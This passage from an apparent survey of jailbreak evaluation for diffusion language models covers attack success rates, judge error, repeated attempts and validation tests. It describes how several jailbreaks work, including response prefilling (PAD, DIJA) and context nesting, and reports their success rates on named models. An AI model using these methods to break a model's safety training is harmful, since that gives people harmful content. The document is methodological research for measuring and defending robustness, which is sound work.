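An attack that works once in a hundred attempts ($p = 0.01$) gets an ASR of about 60% when allowed $K = 90$ attempts, since $1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60$. With 400 attempts, it would get about 98%. Ninety is a realistic number of attempts, since Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds each.

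But the formula is a poor way to predict an ASR from a single-attempt rate. Adaptive attacks use earlier failures to choose the next prompt, so their attempts aren't independent. Requests also differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but the ASR after 90 attempts is about 42%.

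Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge independently flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful, then 50 attempts produce at least one false success on about 39.5% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This seems to happen with real attacks. The Best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may make up to 10,000 attempts on each request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that really are harmful).

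In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, repeated sampling raised both real and false successes. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, with no attack and at an ordinary sampling setting. With a single attempt, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With a hundred, it was 100% under the keyword rule and 50% under the rubric judge, and one researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the keyword successes were incoherent text, but the model did eventually give harmful answers to a good share of the requests, all of which it had refused the first time.

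The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a text-only attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, across five separate searches, while DeepInception was allowed only one response. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so the change can't be attributed to the response limit alone. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

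Similar mismatches occur in published comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 and 31% for GCG. The first figure was based on 392 responses per request and the second on one. In a separate test, they sent Llama 2 unaltered requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests, while that study's best attack had scored 88% with a different judge. Both figures probably overstate the danger, because a model has no good reason to refuse many of the 160 requests. Even so, the success rate of unaltered requests is a fair baseline only if they get as many attempts as the attack.

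On a new architecture, an evaluator also has to decide what counts as an attempt. An autoregressive model with greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so running a prompt 90 times provides no more information than running it once. DiffusionGemma starts each block from random tokens, so its responses may vary even if it always picks the most probable token. An attacker who can read the intermediate denoising steps also sees perhaps a dozen drafts of each block, and counting any harmful draft as a success gives the attacker that many chances instead of one. If customers see only finished text, the evaluator should count only the finished response.

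Computation is no easier to match. An autoregressive model needs about 512 passes to write 512 tokens. DiffusionGemma needs about 24, at its average of 12 denoising steps per block, but each pass covers a whole block. Giving two attackers the same number of responses or passes therefore wouldn't give them equal resources. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, measures the resources an attack uses in tokens, including those of any helper models, and in elapsed time. These measures carry over fairly well between architectures, but a token count doesn't show how often a diffusion model revised each token, so the number of denoising steps should be reported too. Yet of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 assessed attacks by ASR alone. Where resources allow, measuring the ASR at several values of $K$ is better than choosing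 one, and the resulting curve can also help to diagnose mismatch.

### The settings of the target

Benchmarks usually test a model in a standard state, with its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything) or none. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether the results hold in other states. They prepared prompts for three attacks on seven open chat models in the standard state, then reused them, changing only the system prompt. The five alternative system prompts gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious or extraverted one, and had nothing to do with safety.

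In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one alternative state gave a higher ASR than the standard one. But we would expect 17 or 18 such pairs even if the six states differed only by chance, because the standard one would then have the highest ASR in about one pair out of six.

The size of the changes is much better evidence. The ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% under an attack that needs output probabilities. A change of system prompt can also protect a model. One such change cut the ASR of an attack that needs the weights from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared, which changed an ASR of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

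The 2% for Llama 2 is also far below the 90% that Chao and colleagues reported when they ran a version of the same attack on the same model with a different set-up.

Plain requests had an ASR of 0% in every state, so a quick check without attacks would have found nothing wrong. No personality was consistently dangerous. For example, the conscientious one raised the ASR on Llama 2 7B by 56 points under one attack but by only 4 and 0 points under the other two. Since there is no standard worst case to test, it makes more sense for an evaluator to use the system prompts the model will have when deployed, plus a few ordinary alternatives.

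Park and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed in their main experiments. An evaluator who also tests several decoding settings on a diffusion model should vary the settings and the system prompt separately, to learn which one changed the ASR.

### When two ASRs can be compared

Evaluators often want to say that a new model is safer than an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of the underlying probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests are of interest, and what the attacker is allowed to do. They set two conditions that together make a comparison between ASRs meaningful.

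The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response fails this condition, and more data would not help. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

The second is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to be an accurate measure of its own probability. Unsuitable requests can violate it. In the collection of 160 requests mentioned above, ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering them would clearly do so in only one case. Judge errors can violate it too. If $\alpha$ is the true probability of success, the expected ASR for one attempt per request is

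$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags.

In their example, two models are equally safe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On model A, it catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the expected ASR is 0.46. On model B, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the expected ASR is 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report of a similar problem with a real model. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two judges often counted as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake with other models.

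The formula also shows how a judge that misses harmful responses can make a model look safer than it is. If a judge catches only 39% of harmful responses, as Llama Guard did in JailbreakBench's test, and makes no false alarms, a true rate of 10% is measured as about 4%. An evaluator comparing a diffusion model with an autoregressive one therefore needs the judge's error rates on each model's responses, even if the same judge scores both.

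### Validating a judge on the new model's own responses

*SpeechJBB* (2026), a benchmark for models that take spoken input, shows how to check a judge on an unfamiliar type of model. Its judge, GPT-4.1, labels responses as refused, deflected (off-topic and no help to the attacker) or jailbroken. In 360 comparisons with two human annotators, it gave the same label 306 times (85%). The annotators agreed with each other 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the condition. Because deflection had its own label, the comparisons also showed that the judge confused deflected and jailbroken responses 39 times, but refused and jailbroken ones only twice.

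The same data show why similar totals aren't enough to validate a judge. The judge counted 120 responses as jailbroken and the humans 115, yet they disagreed in 41 of the 360 comparisons. One of Xu and colleagues' measures of judge quality is the gap between the judge's ASR and the human one, which here would be under two percentage points. They also use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and doesn't let opposite errors cancel out.

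For a new architecture, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Define success before reading any responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts partial compliance and above as harmful. The definition should also cover mixed responses, and broken or off-topic text should have its own label.
2. Collect and save responses from the new model to plain requests and to every attack, in each mode and setting that the benchmark will use.
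3. Run the judge, then draw one random sample from the responses it counts as harmful and another from those it counts as harmless.
4. Have at least two people label both samples without knowing the judge's verdict, the model or the attack. Measure how often they agree, and limit their exposure to disturbing material.
5. Work out the judge's errors in each sample and correct the ASR. Where there are enough labels, do this separately for each attack.
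6. If the ASR allows several attempts per request, also read the responses that turned requests into successes, because false alarms accumulate there.
7. Repeat the check on any model that the new one will be compared with.
8. If the judge does badly, revise its instructions or replace it, and test the new version on responses that nobody used to revise it.

For step 5, let $q$ be the share of responses that the judge counts as harmful, $a$ the share of those that people confirm, and $b$ the share of the supposedly harmless ones that people find harmful. With one response per request,

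$$\text{corrected ASR} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 500 responses as harmful, an ASR of 4%. Human reviewers confirm that 15 of the 20 are harmful, and find 6 harmful responses in a random sample of 120 from the other 480. The corrected ASR is $0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.078$, or 7.8%, nearly twice the original. Correcting only for false alarms, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, would have lowered the original 4% to 3%.

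When the ASR is low, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into the responses that the judge passed as harmless. Six harmful responses in 120 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%, which puts the corrected ASR between roughly 5% and 13%. Even if people had found no harmful responses among the 120, up to about 2.5% of the responses the judge passed could still be harmful.

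## Diffusion language models: what the attack studies found

Most of the evidence on jailbreaking diffusion language models comes from three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which generate text by filling in masked tokens. LLaDA was trained as a diffusion model from the start, while Dream was converted from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. MMaDA handles images as well as text.

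### The parallel-decoding attack

In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a tailored attack called PAD, short for parallel decoding. PAD needs access to part of the response and relies on the model's tendency to make the rest consistent with a few fixed words, wherever those words stand. The researchers tested PAD on four models with harmful requests from AdvBench. They compared it with plain requests, ready-made sets of GCG and PAIR prompts, and an older attack that fixes the opening of the response. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, judged the responses.

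| Model | Plain request | GCG prompts | PAIR prompts | Fixed opening | PAD (weakest to strongest of four variants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 0% | 0% | 40% | 34% | 20% to 90% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 6% | 2% | 0% | 70% | 18% to 86% |
| MMaDA base | 58% | 31% | 2% | 88% | 58% to 91% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 48% | 46% | 6% | 52% | 76% to 97% |

The fairest baseline for PAD is the fixed opening, because it also inserts text into the response. PAD's strongest variant beat it by 16 percentage points on LLaDA-Instruct, 3 on MMaDA base, 45 on MMaDA-MixCoT and 56 on LLaDA base. Tailoring clearly helps, but the gain varies widely between models. On LLaDA-Instruct, access to the response seems to account for most of the rise from 6% to 86%.

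The four variants of PAD differ only in the wording of the fixed text. On LLaDA-Instruct they scored 18%, 46%, 74% and 86%. Their average of 56% is lower than the older attack's 70%. An evaluator who wants a lower bound on the worst case should use the best variant. But the architecture-specific design may not explain all of that variant's 16-point lead over the older attack, because PAD was tested with four wordings and the older attack with one.

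The LLaDA base model, in the top row of the table, has a plain-request rate of 0% even though it was never trained to refuse requests. The most likely reason is that a base model often doesn't treat a request as something to answer, though the Llama 2 base model in Qi and colleagues' experiments answered most harmful requests under a different set-up. PAD reaches 90% on the LLaDA base model, presumably by getting it to answer at all, since there is no safety training to defeat. Some of PAD's gain on LLaDA-Instruct could come from the same effect.

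Diffusion did not make the MMaDA models safe, since they complied with about half of the plain requests. The 97% attack success rate (ASR) in Zhang and colleagues' abstract is for a model that already had an ASR of 48% on plain requests. On MMaDA base, PAIR prompts cut the ASR from 58% to 2%. That model is hardly robust, because it complied with most plain requests, so the PAIR prompts must have made the attack less effective, perhaps by confusing the model or leading it off topic.

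Zhang and colleagues explain why older attacks fail by looking at which tokens LLaDA predicts with confidence. After a plain harmful request, LLaDA predicts a refusal at the start of the response and end-of-text markers across much of the rest. Fixing the opening removes that refusal, but the model still tends to stop early, and the response may turn back into a refusal. This explanation fits the result for MMaDA-MixCoT, where fixing the opening raised the success rate only 4 points above that of plain requests. It fits LLaDA-Instruct less well, since the same attack worked 70% of the time on that model.

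Zhang and colleagues also did not try the same GCG and PAIR prompts on autoregressive models, a comparison their conclusion needs. They ran three such models, but only to compare how fast they generate text. Their results show that the prompts fail on LLaDA-Instruct, but not how well the prompts would have worked on an autoregressive model of similar size and training.

The ASR also depended on generation settings. In a version of PAD that confined the fixed words to the early part of the response, the ASR on LLaDA-Instruct was 58.5% with 32 denoising steps and 82% with 64. It was 80% with room for 512 tokens in the response and 54% with room for 1,024. An evaluator who tested only one configuration could have missed a difference of more than 20 points.

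### The case for real protection

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, He and colleagues presented the opposite view. They ran GCG, an attack that requires access to the model's weights, against LLaDA-1.5 on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench and got an attack success rate of 16%. They cite a rate of about 50% for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of about the same size. They also tried three text-only attacks on HarmBench, and each did worse on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

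Their explanation is that every denoising step removes some of the attack's influence. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe responses, and let $x_t$ be the state of the response with $t$ denoising steps to go, so that $x_0$ is the finished text. They define the distance from safety as the probability that the response is unsafe:

$$D(x_t, \mathcal{S}) = 1 - P[x_t \in \mathcal{S}].$$

They then assume that each step shrinks this distance by some factor $\alpha_t$, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

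$$D(x_{t-1}, \mathcal{S}) \le \alpha_t\, D(x_t, \mathcal{S}).$$

Suppose an attack pushes the response to a distance of at most $\delta$ when $t^*$ steps remain. Applying the inequality once for each remaining step gives

$$D(x_0, \mathcal{S}) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t.$$

The finished response is therefore unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$ if the product of the factors is at most $\epsilon/\delta$. This is the paper's proposition, and the argument above is its full proof.

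The protection the proposition implies depends on the size of the factors. If an attack makes the response unsafe with probability 0.8 and 32 steps remain, a factor of 0.9 at every step reduces the final probability to below 3%, but a factor of 0.99 reduces it only to 58%. The proposition also implies the most protection when the attack comes early, because more steps remain to undo it.

### Testing the argument

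The argument depends entirely on the assumption, which He et al. present as a hypothesis and motivate by analogy with physics. They reason that denoising moves a response towards text that the model finds probable, and that safety training has made safe text probable. But a jailbreak prompt is designed to make a harmful answer the probable one. When it succeeds, denoising should move the response towards harm.

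The proposition also treats an attack as a single perturbation. A jailbreak prompt remains in the model's context and can influence every denoising step, so it is unclear why its effect should fade over successive steps.

As evidence that the distance shrinks, He and colleagues sampled responses at each denoising step and counted the share that contained no phrase from a list of refusal expressions. The average share fell as denoising went on. This measure uses the keyword rule again and has the same faults. The list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer that contains either one counts as safe. The first few steps also often produce fragments, which are less likely to contain a complete refusal phrase, so the measured distance might fall only because the text becomes readable.

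The paper's own appendix gives another reason for doubt. ReNeLLM, a text-only attack, succeeded on 64% of the JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA-1.5, and the measured distance stayed high throughout, as the theory would predict. On LLaDA-Instruct the attack succeeded on 63%, but the distance fell steadily. The distance can therefore fall even when most attacks succeed, which makes it a poor indicator of safety.

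He and colleagues also multiply the estimated factors together and find a product well below 1 for attacks that fail and close to 1 for attacks that succeed. Since they estimate each factor as the ratio of two neighbouring distances, everything in between cancels:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat D(x_{t-1})}{\hat D(x_t)} = \frac{\hat D(x_0)}{\hat D(x_T)}.$$

The product only compares the last distance with the first, so it restates the finding that failed attacks end in more refusal phrases and adds no evidence about what the intermediate steps contributed.

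He and colleagues measured the 16% while forcing LLaDA-1.5 to write strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with autoregressive models fair. This removes one of the main differences between the two kinds of model, so the result is poor evidence about diffusion as people normally use it. The 50% for Llama-3-8B comes from another group's paper, and the two models had different training data and safety training. Any of these differences could produce the 34-point gap. He and colleagues measured GPT-4o themselves, but it is a far more capable model, which may help it understand a convoluted prompt and write an answer harmful enough to count as a successful attack.

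In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by running PAIR and a well-known hand-written prompt on four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones. They judged the two groups comparably resistant, and they credit safety training for the diffusion models' resistance.

On JailbreakBench, Wen and colleagues found that plain harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct and Dream, and 33% of the time on MMaDA-MixCoT. The PAIR attack succeeded 0% of the time on Dream, 29% on LLaDA-Instruct and 42% on MMaDA-MixCoT. All these models generate text in much the same way, so something else, most likely training, must account for a large part of their safety.

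These findings don't rule out that denoising can help. In LLaDA, a token never changes once the model has kept it, so the fragments of agreement that He and colleagues saw disappear must have been provisional predictions. A model that drafts an agreeing opening can drop it before keeping those tokens, a chance that an autoregressive model lacks. The evidence so far doesn't show how often this prevents a harmful answer.

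### A text-only attack that gets through

He and colleagues found the limit of the protection themselves. ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside a larger task. With the rewording alone, the ASR on LLaDA-Instruct fell from 63% to 9%. They therefore kept only the surrounding task, in an attack they call context nesting. It needs only text input, with no repeated attempts or helper model, and relies on the model attending to the larger task at the expense of judging the request inside it.

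| Model | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 86% | 78% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87% | 79% |
| Dream | 33% | 14% |

They also tried the attack by hand on Gemini Diffusion, an experimental Google model that had no public API. The model produced unsafe output for 5 of 10 requests. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but the result shows that the weakness is not limited to small research models.

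He and colleagues describe context nesting as a failure mode of diffusion models, but it looks more like a general weakness of chat models that diffusion doesn't fix. They took the idea from ReNeLLM, an attack developed for autoregressive models, and ReNeLLM did even better on GPT-4o. Evaluators may therefore be able to reuse old attacks on a new architecture with little change, if those attacks don't depend on the order of generation.

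### Why safety holds or fails during denoising

Wen and colleagues' attack, DIJA, needs access to part of the response, where it mixes fixed words with blanks. It relies on the model keeping the fixed words and filling the blanks to fit them. They offer two reasons why a diffusion model that refuses plain requests can still be jailbroken. The first is that the model uses context on both sides of a blank, so later words in the response can lead it to fill earlier blanks with harmful text. The second is that it fills in many tokens at once, which gives it less opportunity to detect a harmful passage and stop. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because autoregressive chat models also tend to continue a harmful passage that an attacker has inserted.

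Dream's robustness depended heavily on whether the attacker could write part of the response. Under text-only attacks it was the safest of the four models, with an ASR of 0% for plain requests and 11.5% for ReNeLLM on JailbreakBench. DIJA, which fills in part of the response in advance, reached 90%. Dream had evidently learned in safety training to refuse at the start of a blank response, which helps little when part of the answer is already written.

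The keyword rule is particularly misleading for this type of attack. On HarmBench, DIJA scored 96.3% against LLaDA-Instruct by the keyword rule and 55.5% by the HarmBench classifier. A response that is partly the attacker's own words has little room for a refusal phrase, whether or not the model adds anything harmful.

Wen and colleagues also give an example in which LLaDA-1.5 refused a request when the response length was short but answered it when the length was longer. This is only one request, but it shows that the length an evaluator sets in advance can affect whether a model refuses or gives a harmful answer. As a first attempt at a remedy, they trained models to refuse DIJA-type prompts, and refusals rose considerably. This suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from gaps in safety training so far, which developers can address without giving up diffusion.

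Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, examined individual denoising steps in LLaDA-Instruct. Under a jailbreak prompt, the model assigned high probabilities to both refusal and compliance words, at different positions in the same response. The researchers argue that LLaDA's usual rule of keeping its most confident predictions favours the compliance words. When they instead chose at random which tokens to keep, the ASR on a set of jailbreak prompts fell by about 10 points, but the text became less fluent.

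Li and colleagues then forced a single refusal word into the first position at different steps of a 64-step run. The earlier they did it, the more the ASR fell. Fixing a compliant opening from the start raised the ASR on plain harmful requests by about 77 points. They call this denoising-path dependence, meaning that once the model has kept a token, every later step depends on it.

This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' hypothesis of stepwise reduction, under which early interference should matter least. Both can hold only if stepwise reduction applies to provisional predictions, which the model can still drop, and path dependence applies to tokens it has kept. In that case, denoising gives some protection against attackers who can only send text, but very little against those who can write into the response.

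Li and colleagues used these findings to build a defence that adds randomness to the early steps and repairs the first block if it looks suspicious. According to their abstract, it cuts the average ASR across six attacks or prompt sets and four models from 47.9% to 14.7%. In the detailed results, the defence alone cuts the average to 27.8%, and reaching 14.7% also requires a safety reminder in the system prompt.

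On LLaDA-Instruct, the reminder alone cut PAD's ASR from 93.7% to 30.6%, but DIJA's only from 98.7% to 97.5%. On Dream, it hardly affected PAD either. LLaDA-Instruct could evidently still refuse under PAD when prompted to, so even an attack designed for diffusion models doesn't completely disable a model's safety training.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, tried to fit the known attacks into one picture. Their analysis, from September 2026, treats safety training as a barrier between safe and harmful responses. They measure which side a half-finished response is on by

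$$\Delta E = \log \frac{P(\text{the finished response is safe})}{P(\text{the finished response is harmful})},$$

which is positive on the safe side. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Bach and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of 36 words typical of refusals with those of 32 words typical of compliance, at each position that is still masked.

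Even before three models had filled in any tokens, their ratio of refusal to compliance words was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Much of what makes a model refuse a plain request therefore seems to happen at the very start, as one would expect if safety training in diffusion models mainly affects the early steps.

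Bach and colleagues identify two ways past the barrier. An attack can disguise the request at the start, as PAD and DIJA do by placing words in the response. The ratio then no longer identifies the request as harmful, since an attacked request had a higher ratio than a harmless one only 15% to 49% of the time. Under these attacks, $\Delta E$ began near zero and fell to the harmful side. Alternatively, an attack can leave the start alone and interfere during denoising, which also requires access to the response. The model partly recovered when Bach and colleagues interfered at step 1 of 128, but not when they did so at step 8.

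That result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that early intervention had the largest effect. But the later intervention was also larger, because more of the response was already in place at step 8 than at step 1. Li and colleagues changed one word each time, so theirs is the cleaner test of timing, although they tested only a word of refusal.

Bach and colleagues also prove that crossing the barrier leaves a trace. If $\Delta E$, added up over the masked positions, goes from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$, the model's predictions must change along the way by a total of at least

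$$\frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2 - t_1)\, M\, G^2},$$

where $M$ is the largest number of masked positions in that period and $G$ measures how sensitive the ratio is to changes in the predictions. Twice the margin of safety means at least four times the change. The proof assumes that the model predicts each position independently within a step. The bound helps a defender to detect attacks, but doesn't show that attacks are hard to carry out.

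In their tests, every attack variant that escaped detection also failed to produce harmful content. But they varied only known attacks, one parameter at a time, so it remains unclear whether an attacker who optimised against the detector could beat it. Like He and colleagues, they judge safety by looking for particular words. The English word lists worked poorly on Chinese prompts, so they derived new lists that worked better. Their idea of a barrier helps organise the attacks, but it is too early to treat the barrier as a measured property of diffusion models.

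A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive model can also inherit the weak points of the original model's safety training, as Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*.

### One model, many scores

Many researchers have tested LLaDA-Instruct, so their results can be checked against one another. Each column heading gives the source and the set of requests.

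| Attack | Zhang and colleagues, AdvBench | Li and colleagues, AdvBench | He and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Wen and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Wen and colleagues, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6% | – | 15% | 0% | 17.7% |
| GCG | 2% | 0% | – | 12% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 0% | – | 18% | 29% | 43.6% |
| ReNeLLM | – | – | 63% | 80% | 34.2% |
| Context nesting | – | – | 86% | – | – |
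| PAD | 86% | 93.7% | – | – | – |
| DIJA | – | 98.7% | – | 81% | 55.5% |

Results within a row vary widely. PAIR ranges from 0% to 43.6%, and ReNeLLM, which scored 0.33% in *Beyond Token Positions*, reaches 80% here. Even the plain-request rate on JailbreakBench is 15% in one study and 0% in another. He et al. used GPT-4o as the judge, while Wen et al. used Llama-3-70B, and their generation settings may also have differed.

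Every score for PAD and DIJA in the table is above 50%, though the 86% is the best of Zhang and colleagues' four variants, two of which scored 18% and 46%. GCG's highest score was 24.3%, in a test where plain requests scored 17.7%. Of the attacks listed, GCG relies most on exact probabilities and an affirmative opening, so benchmark mismatch would produce low scores like these. They cannot be explained by LLaDA-Instruct simply being hard to jailbreak by text, because ReNeLLM and context nesting scored high against it.

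### What Google has published about DiffusionGemma

All of these studies concern masked models much smaller than the ones companies now offer. The main public statement on DiffusionGemma's safety is in its model card, the summary Google published with the weights. According to the card, the model went through "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Google's proprietary Gemini models. These included automated and human tests and covered child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the model without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations", large improvements over earlier generations of Gemma, and few unjustified refusals.

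Testing without filters is the right choice for a model that anyone can download, since users can leave the filters off. But the card lists no attack suite and gives no rates for plain requests or jailbreaks, so readers can't tell whether the testers tried any attacks, let alone ones suited to a diffusion model. Google also says the results hold "across all model sizes", although the card describes only one size of DiffusionGemma. Google may have copied the wording from the card for the Gemma 4 family. If so, it is unclear how much of the passage is based on tests of the diffusion model itself.

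The benchmarks in the main results of the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* all test capability, but they show how much the mode of generation matters. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 69.1% by diffusion and 84.2% when the same weights generated text from left to right. The Gemma 4 model from which Google converted it scored 88.3%. If conversion changed the model's mathematical performance this much, it may have changed its refusals too. Google adapted the data for the final stage of training from Gemma 4's, and the report lists helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following as examples of what that stage was meant to improve.

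DiffusionGemma is also a better model than LLaDA for testing stepwise reduction, because it can revise any token until the block is finished. Its later steps can therefore correct an early mistake in the text itself, which LLaDA's can't. The same ability would let the model replace a refusal with compliance, so an evaluator has to measure the effect in both modes before counting it as protection.

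## Tests that separate robustness from mismatch

When a new model gets a low ASR, an evaluator can run six tests to find out whether the model resisted the attacks or the attacks didn't fit it. The easiest test uses figures that most benchmark runs already contain, while others need a second model or access to the weights. Each test can mislead, so an evaluator should use several before drawing a conclusion.

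### Compare each attack with the plain request

An attacker can always send a harmful request unmodified. An attack that succeeds less often than the unmodified request hinders the attacker, so its low ASR is no evidence that the model is robust.

Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, report several such cases. These are some of their ASRs on HarmBench's requests:

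| Attack | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AIM (a well-known hand-written prompt) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| AutoDAN (an automatic search for prompts) | 11.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 24.3% | 6.7% | 38.5% |
| PAIR | 43.6% | 1.5% | 40.0% |

MMaDA-MixCoT gives harmful answers to more than a quarter of plain requests, but an evaluator who ran only AutoDAN and ReNeLLM on it would have reported a very safe model. On JailbreakBench, it gave harmful answers to 57% of plain requests, and GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and ReNeLLM all scored lower, between 1% and 49%.

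The comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same set-up, and they may not. For LLaDA-Instruct, the HarmBench figures for plain requests, GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM match those of Wen and colleagues to the decimal, so Gan and colleagues probably copied them, while the AutoDAN figures seem to be their own. On JailbreakBench, however, Gan and colleagues' figures differ from Wen and colleagues', and the gap between plain requests and AutoDAN on MMaDA-MixCoT is even wider (57% against 1%), so mixed set-ups can't explain the whole pattern.

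A simple precaution is to treat the plain request as one of the attacks and count a request as broken if any attack breaks it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend this kind of scoring for image classifiers. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{B}$ that includes the plain request, it gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a \in \mathcal{B}} J\big(M(a(g_i)),\, g_i\big) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{B}} \mathrm{ASR}(a, M).$$

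Suppose that out of 200 requests, the plain version works on 58 and an attack works on 60, with 20 in common. Each succeeds about 30% of the time, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 98 requests, or 49%. The combined rate can never fall below the plain-request rate, but each added attack also produces more responses that the judge could wrongly mark as successful jailbreaks.

The test has no power when the plain-request rate is zero, as it is for Dream, because no attack can score lower. A score below the plain-request rate also doesn't show that the architecture caused it. AIM is so well known that LLaDA-Instruct may have learned to refuse it, which would explain why AIM scored 0% when plain requests scored 17.7%.

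Reading the responses to failed attacks helps to tell these cases apart. If most are refusals, the model probably recognised the request or the attack. If most are off-topic or broken, the model probably failed to interpret the prompt correctly. On masked diffusion models, an evaluator with access to output probabilities could also use the ratio of refusal to compliance words that Bach and colleagues measure before the model has filled in any tokens. A high ratio under an attack prompt would suggest that the model still detects a harmful request. The ratio's accuracy depends on the words chosen. In one of their checks, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 95% of the time with five well-chosen words, but only 80% of the time with a list of poorly chosen synonyms.

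### Run the attack where it should work

An attack may fail only because it has a bug. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the attack on models that other researchers have already attacked successfully, on an undefended version of the model under test, and on models deliberately made vulnerable. Laboratory scientists call such checks positive controls.

The easiest control is to run the same attack on an older chat model with a published attack success rate (ASR). GCG reached 80% on Vicuna in JailbreakBench, so if an evaluator's copy of GCG reaches only 10% on Vicuna with the same requests, judge and budget, a low score on the new model is not evidence of robustness. If the copy gets close to 80%, the code works on an autoregressive model, but the attack may still be unsuitable for a diffusion model.

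The next control is a version of the new model without safety training. A copy of the chat model fine-tuned to stop refusing is better than a base model, provided it still does as well as the original on harmless tasks. A base model, like LLaDA's, may not respond to a request with an answer.

A copy of the model with its refusals removed answers most harmful requests without an attack, so the test measures how much the attack reduces its compliance. If the copy complies with 95% of plain requests but only 30% of the same requests under attack, the attack is garbling them. If it complies with 90% under attack, the requests are still intelligible to it, and the released model's failures to comply probably come from its safety training. The attack could still be bad at overcoming refusals in this architecture, which this test can't detect because the copy's refusals have been removed.

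Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a control for this problem in image classifiers. Attackers there try to make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. The researchers:

1. kept most of the network and replaced its final layer with a new one that sorts images into two classes;
2. trained the new layer so that at least one permitted change to each test image was certain to flip the class;
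3. ran the original attack on the altered network, to see whether it found such a change;
4. searched at random with about as many tries, because a weakness that random search can find is too easy a test.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences. For eleven of them, the attack in the original paper failed to find the planted weakness. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven, and the researchers then broke the other two. So in this sample, every attack that failed the test had made the defence look stronger than it was.

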